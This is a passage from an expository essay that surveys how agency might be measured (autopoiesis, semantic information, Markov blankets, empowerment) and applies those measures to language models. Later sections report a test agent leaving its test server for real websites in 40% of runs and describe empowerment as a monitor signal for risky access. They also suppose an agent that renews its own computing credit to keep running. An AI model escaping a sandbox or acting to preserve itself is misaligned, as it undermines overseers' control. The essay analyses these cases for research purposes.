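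The method is impractical for large systems without substantial approximations. Even a pattern of 20 variables has about 5 × 10¹³ possible partitions, and an analyst would have to test many candidate patterns. The analyst would also need the probabilities of those patterns, either from a model or estimated from data. The method produces a list of entities, most of which may not be agents. Biehl notes that soap bubbles qualify as entities, and he leaves the definition of goals to future work.

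His measure also uses probabilities without interventions, so it can group things that do not affect each other into one entity. Each of the two street lamps is on with probability 1/2, and both are on together with probability 1/2, so the pattern "both lamps on" scores 1 bit and counts as an entity. If an engineer switched one lamp off by hand, the other would stay lit.

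## Must an agent maintain itself?

Two street lamps on a shared timer may count as one entity, but if the timer fails, they go dark and are otherwise unharmed. A bacterium that stops working soon falls apart. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference makes the bacterium an agent. On their view, only something that has to keep itself in existence can have goals.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produces its own parts. The standard example is a cell, which builds its own membrane and enzymes. A candle flame is not autopoietic because it doesn't make its wick. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that a cell's proteins fold correctly only if the chemistry inside the cell is closely regulated, which depends on transport through the membrane.

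Autopoiesis usually goes with precariousness. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain in *The Problem of Meaning* that a network is precarious if each of its processes would break down without the support of the others.

### From staying alive to having goals

Jaeger argues that AI systems imitate agency without having it. His argument has four premises:

- An agent sets and pursues goals of its own.
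- A goal is a system's own only if it arises from the way the system is organised.
- An organism's goal of staying alive arises in this way, because the organism produces itself and would disintegrate if it stopped.
- AI systems do not produce themselves, and people supply their objectives.

It follows that AI systems are tools of agents and not agents themselves.

The premise about staying alive needs the most defence, because a thing can persist without having persistence as a goal. One defence is that self-production explains why an organism has the parts it has. A cell contains a protein that brings in sugar partly because earlier copies brought in the sugar that powered the production of new ones. The protein's effect helps explain its presence, much as a purpose would. This explanation doesn't apply to a pendulum, which stays within its limits but makes none of its parts.

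Still, many goals do not serve the survival of the organism that has them. Pacific salmon die after spawning. Jaeger accepts that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, and says most of these sacrifices benefit offspring or relatives. He treats human suicide as a curious exception. A defender could say self-production makes goals possible without determining what they are. This claim is more plausible, but it leaves open whether something else could make goals possible too.

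### Could software produce itself?

Jaeger grants that people can simulate autopoiesis, as researchers have done with self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata and programs that rewrite their own rules. He objects that computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them, and the enzymes' folding depends on chemistry that the genes do not encode. A program, by contrast, does not build the processor that runs it. In his view, adding a robot body does not help, because people still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules connecting them to the program. An algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to meet his standard.

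He also points out that someone can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how it performs, so the program spends no energy on persisting. The contrast with living things is weaker than it looks, because some of them also do almost nothing to persist for long periods. Examples are human embryos, which clinics freeze for years and then thaw, and dormant bacterial spores.

Self-production is also never complete. People cannot make vitamin C, and many parasites rely on their hosts for much more. If organisms can take some essential parts from outside, a robot that repaired a few of its own components would differ from them only in degree. Jaeger could reply that the robot's repairs do not form a closed network in which every part depends on the others, but he would need to say how much of the network may lie outside the organism.

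Jaeger also made predictions about AI capability. He listed seven features of general intelligence and held that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning could be formalised. He argued that organisms live in a "large world" where they must work out which problems matter, whereas everything in an algorithm's world is already well defined. He thought algorithms had no realistic prospect of dealing with ambiguity or using common sense, and that artificial general intelligence was more likely to come from a biological laboratory. These were judgements about the language models of 2023 and are now of historical interest. His argument about organisation is unaffected, because a system could outperform people at every task without making any of its own parts.

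### How much does information matter for survival?

Jaeger's criterion does not provide a numerical measure. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose one that is also based on a system's continued existence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to keep existing.

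To measure it, a researcher distinguishes the system from its surroundings, then chooses a period of time, a range of starting conditions and a viability function, which scores how well the system persists. The value of the information is the viability the system loses when the researcher scrambles its correlations with its surroundings. LuValle and colleagues similarly compare outcomes with a channel intact and disrupted.

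If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the following year, so any correlation they had with their old fields did almost nothing to preserve them. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean is also about as likely to last the next hour. But birds that remember where they have hidden food are more likely to die within a year if we move them to a different forest.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate a forager in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The forager starts in the middle, at location 3, and moves towards a target stored in its memory. It eats if it comes within one step of the food, and it dies if it goes too long without eating. Normally its target is the food's true location, so it has log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits of information about where the food is.

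If we scramble the target completely, the forager still eats whenever the food is at 2, 3 or 4, because it starts close enough. When the food is at either end, a random target takes the forager far enough in the right direction two times in five. Its chance of eating is therefore

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

compared with 1 when its information is correct. If one meal is enough for survival, the information is worth 0.24 in probability of survival.

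Not all of the 2.32 bits contribute to this. We can scramble the difference between locations 2, 3 and 4 at no cost, since the forager eats at once in all three cases. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. That takes

2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) = 1.37 bits

which is the forager's semantic information, about 59% of the total.

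Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a different viability function, the negative of the system's entropy, because an organism can survive in only a tiny fraction of its possible states. On this scale the value of the information is 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits of viability for each bit held. The value is large because death in their model is a state of very high entropy. Giving death even more entropy would raise the value without changing the forager's behaviour or the 1.37 bits.

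The forager and the bird start with their information, but a bacterium following sugar gathers it along the way. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy,

I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

where X is the system and Y its surroundings. This measures how much the present state of the surroundings reduces uncertainty about the system's next state, once we know the system's present state.

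### Ranking the test cases

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. This puts the test cases in the order most people would expect. If we scramble a thermostat's readings, the room may get cold but the thermostat will usually be unharmed. If we swap candle flames between similar rooms, they burn as before. A bacterium whose tumbling no longer depends on sugar is more likely to starve. Neither temporal depth nor empowerment clearly placed the bacterium above the thermostat.

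However, semantic information does not require self-production. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's stair sensor carries semantic information, because the robot will eventually fall and break if we scramble the sensor's readings. But the robot makes none of its parts, and Jaeger would not call it an agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

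The amount of semantic information does not show whether the information helps, just as the scores could not separate the corrective controller from the inverting one. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled its senses, so its information has a negative value. Yet it could have as much semantic information as a healthy bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether the amount or the value of semantic information is better for identifying agents.

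Another difficulty is that the speck of dye, which changed colour with the sugar but did nothing for the cell, counts towards semantic information when it should not. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scrambling merges states of the surroundings, as it merged locations 2, 3 and 4. The bacterium needs the difference between rich and poor patches, so we cannot merge them, and everything in the cell that correlates with that difference counts as semantic. If the receptor and the dye are each right nine times in ten and make independent errors, the cell has 0.60 bits of semantic information, although the receptor alone supplies 0.41. An experimenter could solve this by bleaching the dye and watching the cell, and the framework does allow interventions other than merging.

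The score also depends on the starting conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert considered hurricanes over a warm summer sea. If we also included weak storms over cooler water, making strong and weak storms trade places would shorten the strong ones' lives, and hurricanes would seem to have useful information about the ocean. The length of time over which we measure survival matters too, because a bird can survive for an hour without knowing where its food is.

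A more basic problem is that the scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, although they criticise earlier theories in which a scientist assigns the goal from outside. They reply that the function applies to any physical system, and that almost every other goal requires staying in existence. They also hope researchers will be able to derive it from a system's own dynamics. Negative entropy, at least, doesn't always track survival, since a dead, frozen bacterium has less entropy than a living one.

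### Later applications

*Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* applies the framework to simulated foragers that find food with noisy sensors. In *Physics of Life*, a roadmap published in PRX Life, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) discuss this work as evidence for "semantic thresholds". As noise increased, the foragers lost information without losing viability until the noise reached a certain level, after which their viability fell. Viability per bit was highest at this threshold, where the foragers had lost the information they did not need.

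The preprint of the roadmap, *The Physics of Life* (2025), also describes two ideas for laboratory experiments. One uses a flow reactor, a vessel through which chemicals pass continuously. The other uses synthetic cells, which researchers could program to send and respond to chemical signals. Either would test the theory on a physical system, where the boundary and starting conditions are harder to fix than in a simulation.

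*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the approach at a much larger scale, to a model of life and climate on a planet. According to the paper, the scrambling method is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. A computer can almost instantly check the 52 ways of grouping the forager's five locations, but with twenty locations the search would be as large as Biehl's search over partitions.

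*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theory to an engineered system. It defines viability as the probability that the system's state lies in a chosen set at a chosen time. That set could contain the states in which an organism survives or the states that meet a designer's specification. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether the standard is the system's own.

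### Mapping life and death in a simulated cell

If a researcher specifies the limits of survival exactly, it is possible to work out a simple organism's fate from any starting point. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, did this for a simulated cell containing two molecules, each of which speeds up production of the other. With their numbers filled in, the concentrations M₁ and M₂ obey

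dM₁/dt = 1.12 × M₂³/(64 + M₂³) − 0.05M₁

dM₂/dt = 0.24 × M₁³/(64 + M₁³) − 0.05M₂

The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 or if their sum exceeds 20, which makes it burst. It can live indefinitely at M₁ = 13.8 and M₂ = 4.7, a total of 18.5.

Two cells both start with a total of 19.9. The first has M₁ = 12 and M₂ = 7.9. Its total rises by about 0.23 per unit of time, so it soon bursts. The second has M₁ = 16 and M₂ = 3.9. Its total falls by about 0.22 per unit of time, and it recovers. Without the limit on the total, the first cell would have settled into the same healthy state as the second. An analysis of only the equations' long-run behaviour would therefore miss the first cell's death.

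McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starting points and recorded what happened to each, then found the borders between the outcomes geometrically. To find the border for bursting, they located the point where the cell's path just touches the limit before turning back (M₁ = 14.8, M₂ = 5.2) and traced that path backwards in time. The path separates cells that survive from cells that burst.

They also let the cell move between two food sources, always towards the one it needed for its scarcer molecule. When both molecules were already low, this behaviour could not save the cell. Starting points in alternating narrow bands led to death from a lack of M₁ or a lack of M₂. In a model with two interacting cells, they showed that the timing of one cell's death can determine whether the other survives.

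A map like this could provide the viability function that Kolchinsky and Wolpert need. One could scramble what the moving cell senses and count how many starting points change from survival to death. The simulated cell's molecules produce each other, which is part of autopoiesis, but the cell does not make the membrane that bursts. Its precariousness comes from the limits of 0.1 and 20, which McShaffrey and Beer imposed.

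### Habits in place of a metabolism

Building a robot that makes its own body is extremely hard. Kiverstein and colleagues consider an alternative, first proposed by the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo, in which the self-sustaining network consists of behaviour. They call this sensorimotor autonomy.

Their model is a habit such as smoking or drinking coffee every morning. A habit is self-sustaining because performing it strengthens the processes in the brain and body that make it likely to recur. It is also precarious, because it fades if the person stops for long enough. A habit can also set norms of its own. For a smoker, an empty packet is a problem, even though smoking doesn't help her survive. If a robot acquired habits in this way, situations could be good or bad for it depending on whether they let it keep those habits up, even though it had no metabolism.

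This idea is attractive partly because it explains why so many human goals have little to do with staying alive. But closure and precariousness seem too easy to achieve in behaviour. For example, carts on a dirt track make a rut, which guides later carts, and their wheels deepen it. Without traffic, the rut fills in. It is therefore self-sustaining and precarious, but nobody would say that blocking the road was bad for it.

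Kiverstein and colleagues can exclude the rut because they also require adaptivity, which the rut lacks. An adaptive system responds to signs that it is approaching its limits by changing course before it reaches them. For example, a robot would have to detect that one of its habits was weakening and look for opportunities to practise it.

Kiverstein and colleagues propose modelling such a robot with expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to a plan. They cite a bacterium, simulated by Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to follow a chemical gradient by minimising this score. But they acknowledge that most such models specify in advance the courses of action the agent can choose from, so the modeller has already decided much of what is relevant. They expect a robot's history of habits to narrow its options instead, but in 2022 they knew of no formal model with the changing,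 history-dependent dynamics they thought this would require.

### Does function suffice?

Functionalists reject the demand for self-production. They hold that a state is a goal because of what it does, which is to guide the system's choices and bring the system back on course after interference. It does not matter what the system is made of or who makes its parts.

Jaeger argues against pancomputationalism, the view that every real process is a computation. If that were true, an AI system with the right computational properties would have to be an agent. He replies that a simulation of a physical process is different from the process, and he is right that a simulation of digestion doesn't digest food. But functionalists don't have to go as far as claiming that every process is a computation. A computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, and functionalists can say that pursuing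 a goal is more like playing chess than like digesting.

Medical cases give some support to the view that an agent need not maintain itself. A patient whose kidneys have failed may depend on a dialysis machine to do what her kidneys did. If she later needs an artificial heart and a feeding tube, she maintains even less of herself, but her goals do not shrink in proportion. Someone who thinks agents must maintain themselves can reply that her cells are still rebuilding themselves. To test that view properly, we would have to replace her cells too, and our intuitions about such a person are not strong evidence.

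Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, moves closer to the functionalists. He observes that systems such as neural networks may carry meaningful information without the close connection to viability that organisms have, so he proposes to measure whether information has causal power, even if it doesn't help anything survive. This makes the measure far more general, but it also removes the standard of success that let us distinguish a controller that corrects errors from one that makes them worse.

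### Whose goals are they?

The two sides disagree most clearly about whose goals a system pursues. A functionalist would say a chess program has the goal of winning if it reliably finds ways to win, whereas Jaeger holds that winning is the programmer's goal and the program acts on the programmer's behalf.

A goal can be an agent's own even if it came from outside the agent. A bacterium seeks sugar because natural selection built that tendency into its ancestors, not because it chose to. Jaeger could reply that selection isn't an agent and has no purposes to impose. But parents are agents, and a child whose parents bring her up to love music may pursue it as a goal that is fully her own. If so, Jaeger needs to explain why a goal given to a machine could not become the machine's own in the same way.

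One possibility is that she can now revise the goal in light of her other goals. Functionalists can accept this, because revision is something a system does. Another possibility is that the goal no longer depends on her parents' support. On the sensorimotor account of autonomy, a machine could reach the same point if a designer started it on a pattern of behaviour and the machine's own activity then kept the pattern going after the designer had left. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does not meet this condition. Returning keeps the robot running but does nothing to maintain the instruction to return, which a programmer could replace without any resistance from the robot.

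It would help to know what measurable difference ownership makes. In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami propose a "participation criterion", which requires that behaviour directed at an end differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour that is not. The difference must not come from physiology that already has a sufficient explanation of its own. This is a problem for the self-maintenance view as well as for functionalism. Once biologists have described how a cell's enzymes rebuild one another, the goal of staying alive seems to explain nothing more. Froese and colleagues speculate that real ends would appear as extra unpredictability in an organism's physiology, a prediction that still needs experimental tests.

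Without that additional demand, each side has a property it can measure. If a system pursues a target flexibly, we can predict that it will look for another route when someone blocks its path, and if it maintains itself, we can predict how it will fare when people stop repairing and powering it. A system can have either property without the other, so a machine's skill at reaching targets is not evidence that it could maintain itself.

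## Applying the measures to AI systems

Current AI systems are often good at reaching targets but do almost nothing to maintain themselves. Measures such as empowerment and temporal depth do not correspond exactly to either ability. Researchers have developed these measures mainly on grids, cellular automata and simulated organisms. To apply them to a language model, we have to decide where the model ends, what counts as one of its actions and which parts of its surroundings matter.

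### Agency in a T-shaped maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make the most direct attempt, aiming to "phenotype" agency in AI systems. They borrow the term from psychiatrists who fit models to patients' behaviour and look for the parameters that explain a symptom. Their co-authors include Friston and Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment.

They think that definitions based on autonomy and goal-directedness leave out too much, and they draw three criteria from the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of action:

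- Intentionality: the system bases its actions on its own beliefs, desires or plans.
- Rationality: its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can trace its actions causally to those internal states.

An active inference agent meets all three conditions by construction. It has explicit probabilities for hidden states (its beliefs) and for the observations it prefers (its desires), and it combines them by minimising expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues say that such an agent is always rational given its generative model, so any apparent irrationality must come from odd beliefs, odd preferences or a wrong model. If so, the rationality condition cannot distinguish rational active inference agents from irrational ones. A trained language model has no parts labelled as beliefs or desires, so someone would first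 have to find them.

One example is a simulated agent at the junction of a T-shaped maze. It can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with both arrangements equally likely. The cue is an arrow pointing to the cheese. An agent that enters either arm cannot leave, so it observes the same thing at every later step. The agent looks only one step ahead, but it still visits the cue because the arrow provides 1 bit of information and expected free energy rewards information.

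Wilson and colleagues calculate the agent's empowerment from its own beliefs, on the assumption that it is free to choose any action:

| Position | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment (bits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | Intermediate agency |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 | Low agency |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as one option because each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. After the agent has seen the arrow, its three actions lead to three different, predictable observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases empowerment, so a designer need not add empowerment as a separate objective.

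### What the scores depend on

The table describes one agent in three places. Its generative model and preferences stay the same throughout, but in a successful run its score goes from 1 bit to 1.585 bits, then falls to zero when it reaches the cheese. The score reflects the agent's situation more than the agent itself. It also ignores preferences, so an agent that liked shocks, or had no preferences, would get the same three scores if it had the same beliefs. We therefore can't use the score to tell whether a system meets the intentionality criterion.

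The agent's empowerment rises because the cue lets it learn its situation, not because it gains new powers. The same was true of the lamp whose switch works backwards on some days. An observer who could see the cheese would put the agent's empowerment at 1.585 bits from the start, because left, right and the cue would already lead to three different known outcomes. Exploring can also lower an agent's empowerment, at least by its own estimate, if it discovers that a door it thought was open is locked.

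The scores also depend on how the modeller records observations. In the version of the maze supplied with pymdp, a software package for active inference, each of the 24 possible observations combines one of four positions, one of three rewards and one of two arrow directions. The left and right arms produce different observations even before the agent knows where the cheese is, because it can see which arm it is in. Wilson and colleagues point out that empowerment is therefore at its maximum from the beginning.

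They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. In this maze, those are cheese, shock and neither, which brings back the values of 1, 0 and 1.585 bits. This works because the modeller wrote down the preferences. For a trained language model, we would have to discover its preferences before calculating the score.

Wilson and colleagues also consider "actual" empowerment, which covers only the actions that the agent's preferences allow. They note that an agent that loves cheese would always score zero, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. A measure of agency should not score an agent zero for pursuing its goal consistently, and they use potential empowerment instead.

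### Does the governance advice follow?

Wilson and colleagues use the scores to give advice about governing AI. They say systems with zero empowerment respond only to external controls, such as physical constraints. Systems with intermediate empowerment also respond to changes in their preferences, and those with the highest empowerment need social or normative influence that engages their own model of the world.

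In the maze, following this advice would mean changing the method of control twice in a single run. The advice also fails in simple cases. A prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment, but a letter from home may still change his mind. Conversely, a wall across one arm of the maze would still restrict the agent at the cue, reducing its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 1.

To find out whether a system responds to changes in its preferences, someone has to change them and watch what it does. The more a system can do, the harder it probably is for a designer to anticipate and block every harmful option. That is a reason to supplement external controls with other kinds, but it doesn't show that external controls stop working.

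### Where does a language model end?

We can draw the boundary of a language model in at least four places. The narrowest contains only the weights, the fixed numerical parameters that people usually mean when they name a model. A wider boundary contains one running session, with the text so far and the internal activity the model computes from it. A third adds the session's tools, files and notes. The widest contains the whole deployment, with all simultaneous sessions, the servers, the staff who maintain them and the training of later versions.

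*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) applies the blanket condition to engineered systems, using control states as the active states. A direct test would need records of the internal, external, sensory and control states over time.

The weights pass trivially. They don't change while the model is in use, and a constant is statistically independent of everything.

A session in which a language model answers one prompt also meets the Markov blanket condition. Its sensory states are the prompt and its active states are the tokens it writes. The model computes its internal activity from this text and its fixed weights, so anyone with both could in principle recompute that activity exactly, apart from rounding differences between machines. Once the text is known, nothing else outside the session provides further information about the activity. The condition therefore holds by design,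 but a pocket calculator with a complete record of its keys and display would meet it for the same reason.

We can treat the boundary of a session with tools as a Markov blanket only if we record everything that crosses it. If two sessions share a file of notes and we log only their web requests, information can pass between them through the file, so the logged traffic is not a complete blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents algorithms that look for blankets in data about how a system changes over time, and they allow the boundary to move. Someone could run such algorithms on the logs of a group of AI agents. For a whole deployment, the data would also have to include what the staff know and do, which nobody records in full.

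So a strict Markov blanket is easier to establish for software than for a cell, which counts against using blankets to identify agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which offers a general theory of agency, does not claim that every system with a Markov blanket is alive, autonomous or agentive. According to the paper, blankets redescribe dependencies that a system's self-sustaining organisation has already established.

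### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models fit active inference rather well. In training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce the error in its predictions of text, which they compare to perception. Its outputs are its active states, which affect the world when people publish them, follow plans the model wrote or connect the model to other software. Some of the resulting changes appear in the text used to train later models.

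Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues hold that generative AI and living things acquire their models in fundamentally different ways. In their view, organisms learn by acting on their surroundings for a purpose, which gives them a basic understanding and a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues replied in 2023 that the difference is mostly one of degree. They thought the main gap at the time was that a model mostly could not perceive the effects of its own actions, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

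A language model's output becomes part of its own input, and researchers have compared this to a person who cannot distinguish their own actions from outside influences. In Friston's classification, a "strange" particle looks as if it has agency, and its actions can affect its internal states only through its senses. A language model's internal activity depends directly on the fragments of text it has just written, so if those fragments are active states, the model isn't a strange particle, though oddly a thermostat with little noise is.

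The loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe runs through the training of successive models, so a line of models closes it rather than a single session. They accept that successive versions would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. A tool-using session has a much faster loop, since it can edit a file, run a test and read the result within seconds while its weights stay fixed. Kulveit and colleagues count web search and learning from the context as a minimal version of the loop.

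Kulveit and colleagues predicted that closing the loop would make models more agentic, because the models would learn to change the world to match their predictions. A model with tools may well behave more like an agent, but this could be because developers reward it for completing tasks, which can teach it to act effectively without any drive to make the world predictable. To separate the two explanations, we could give a model several equally good ways to finish a task and record the probability it assigned to each tool result. If the prediction is right, the model should favour actions whose results it can predict well. This experiment is feasible because a language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text, which makes surprisal the easiest of these quantities to obtain.

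### Friston on artificial agents

In their paper on the T-maze, Friston and colleagues wrote that generative AI excelled at predicting from past data but lacked a genuine world model, could not reason in real time and struggled with new situations. They proposed active inference to fill these gaps through explicit beliefs, preferences and plans.

Majid Beni, Friston's co-author on temporal depth, also interviewed him for *AI and Agency*, a series on the philosophy site Brains. In a comment on the interview, Wolfgang Stegemann says Friston envisions artificial agents with curiosity and genuine agency, which Stegemann considers speculative. He says that current systems, including language models, lack the necessary body, world model and values of their own, and that the free-energy principle does not explain how physical processes could produce them.

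The claim about world models is the easiest to test, and the evidence does not support flatly denying that language models have them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that causally affected its predictions. Their own experiment found a rough map inside a general language model. Neither result shows that such models have values, or that anything matters to them.

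### How far ahead does the model look?

Showing that a system has temporal depth requires evidence that it represents the consequences of actions it might take. Model weights stored on a disk don't represent such consequences until a computer runs them. While the model is running, researchers can record its internal activity and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict something specific from it.

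Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes of the model's internal activity recovered an approximate map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The activity contained more of the layout and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The measured planning depth therefore depends on when researchers probe the model.

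The result also shows only that the information is present in the model's activity, not that it guides the model's behaviour. A stronger test would alter the internal plan and check whether the moves change to match. Arghal and colleagues did find that the model's actions were broadly consistent with the map they had decoded.

The behavioural results are mixed. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. A planner that understood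 the task perfectly would have no reason to prefer the key, so some of the model's behaviour looks more like habit than planning.

### The complexity gap and a broken website

The complexity gap compares the world's output with and without the regulator. A model that answers one prompt changes nothing outside the text while it answers, so any record of the outside would be the same in both cases and the gap would be zero. (Later, a reader may act on the answer, but the result would then depend heavily on the reader.)

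A model with tools can have a gap. Suppose a website is down in 10% of hours, at random, when nobody looks after it, and in 1% of hours when an AI agent can restart it. By Shannon's formula, a year's hourly record takes about 4,100 bits without the agent and 700 with it, a gap of about 3,400 bits. An engineer could estimate this today by running both versions in a test environment and compressing the logs. But an agent that switched the website off permanently would have a larger gap, about 4,100 bits, because a record in which the site is always down takes almost no bits.

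*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* mentions a tool-using language model and a cell that follows chemicals as two very different things that people now call agents. By the paper's definition, the website would be an agent only when combined with the model that restarts it, just as the aquarium's water was an agent only when combined with its heater.

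A model's weights alone have no gap because they don't regulate anything, but they may share a lot of information with the world. One can estimate how much by using the model's probabilities to compress text it has not seen and comparing the result with that of an ordinary compressor. Much better compression would show that the weights contain a good model of text, but they could still have no agency.

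### Empowerment in trained models

A model answering a single prompt has zero empowerment unless its own output counts as an observation, because nothing else it observes depends on what it does. If the output does count, a model that writes 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has an empowerment of about 8,300 bits, because each sequence it could write produces a different observation. A keypad connected only to its own display gives its user empowerment in the same way.

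With tools, a model can observe effects outside its own text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate a related quantity from records of such sessions. Their "effective empowerment" is the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the present state:

average of I(action; later state | present state)

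This method differs from empowerment proper because it uses the actions the agent actually takes, rather than searching for the action probabilities that would give the most information. It converts observations and actions into lists of numbers. One neural network then scores how well the present observation predicts a later one, and another score also takes the action into account. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three rods, the estimates agreed fairly well with direct calculations.

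Without an instruction to reason in writing before acting, the agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent see its previous three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. These are the best published measurements of what reasoning and memory add while the weights stay fixed.

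Effective empowerment also tended to rise with reward in three of the four areas of WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In another experiment, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration site. Effective empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for valid login entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones; the negative value comes from the approximation. A monitor could therefore flag an action that gives an agent wide access, even if nobody had listed it in advance.

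Some high scores had little to do with useful control. In WebArena's Reddit tasks, one model left the test server for real websites in 40% of its runs, which inflated its score even though it failed its tasks. In a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer, the smaller models scored higher than the larger one because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues conclude that the measure becomes less informative when every model performs very poorly.

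A deeper difficulty, similar to the zero score of the agent that loves cheese, is that the same skill can score differently depending on how much the goals vary between runs. Suppose an agent begins each run at a crossroads and always takes the correct road to its goal. If the goal lies in each of four directions equally often, the agent's choice carries 2 bits of information about where it ends up. If the goal is always to the north, the agent always goes north, so its choice carries no information and the score is zero. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which may partly explain why the measure tracked success so well. The measure would be poor at detecting an AI system that pursued one fixed goal of its own.

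### What would scrambling show?

Measuring a system's semantic information requires a standard for its survival. An AI session that answers one prompt ends when the answer is complete, whether the answer is right or wrong. If we swapped its prompt for another, it would write something different but would be no more likely to break down. Its information about the world therefore does not help it survive.

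The same is usually true of a session with tools, because someone else pays for the computer and decides when to stop it. A researcher could change this in a test environment by requiring an agent to renew its own computing credit to keep running. Scrambling the agent's readings of its credit balance would shorten its run, so the readings would carry semantic information. But the researcher would have imposed the need to survive, as with the limits of 0.1 and 20 for the simulated cell.

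The whole deployment is a better candidate. Companies tend to withdraw models that people stop using, so a model's information about its users may help keep it in service. A company could test this on a small scale by giving some users a version with scrambled information and counting how many stop using it. But the staff would still be maintaining the model, so someone who thinks an agent must maintain itself would attribute agency to the company rather than the model.

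We can still use the scrambling method if we measure task success instead of survival. If we replaced an agent's tool results with those from another session, the drop in its success would show how much it depends on the original results. Song and colleagues' memory experiment is similar. When agents could see fewer of their past steps, both reward and effective empowerment fell.

### The measures side by side

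Reasoning from the definitions, without any measurements, gives these results for the four boundaries:

| | Weights | Session answering one prompt | Session with tools and memory | Whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | Trivial | Exact, given all the text | Exact only if the log is complete | Unknown |
| Planning depth | None | Possibly many fragments | Possibly many actions | Mixed with the plans of staff |
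| Complexity gap | None | Zero | Depends on the output and baseline | No clear baseline |
| Empowerment | Zero | Zero, or very large if its own text counts | Above zero if it can sense its effects | Hard to separate from that of staff and users |
| Semantic information | None | None | None, unless its running depends on what it senses | Probably some |

Published measurements on trained language models cover much less:

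| | Data needed | Can we estimate it now? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | Records of inside, outside and boundary | Yes, in a closed test environment | None known |
| Planning depth | Internal activity, and the effects of altering it | Partly | Arghal and colleagues decoded plans of several moves |
| Complexity gap | Matched runs with and without the model | Yes, roughly, by compression | None known |
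| Empowerment | Many runs, or full access to the environment | Exactly in small games, approximately elsewhere | Song and colleagues estimated a related quantity |
| Semantic information | Survival with and without scrambling | Only with an imposed standard of survival | None known, though Song and colleagues tested the effect of memory on reward |

Connecting the model to tools can raise its scores for the complexity gap and empowerment, as we would expect, but does little to raise its score for semantic information. The blanket condition gets harder to verify as the system does more, so it provides no evidence that the tool-using system is more of an agent.

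### Would it act differently in a different world?

Researchers in AI safety have developed their own measures, which are based on goals and largely leave out persistence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

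Their main example is a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and because of ice the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. Going right therefore brings it cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

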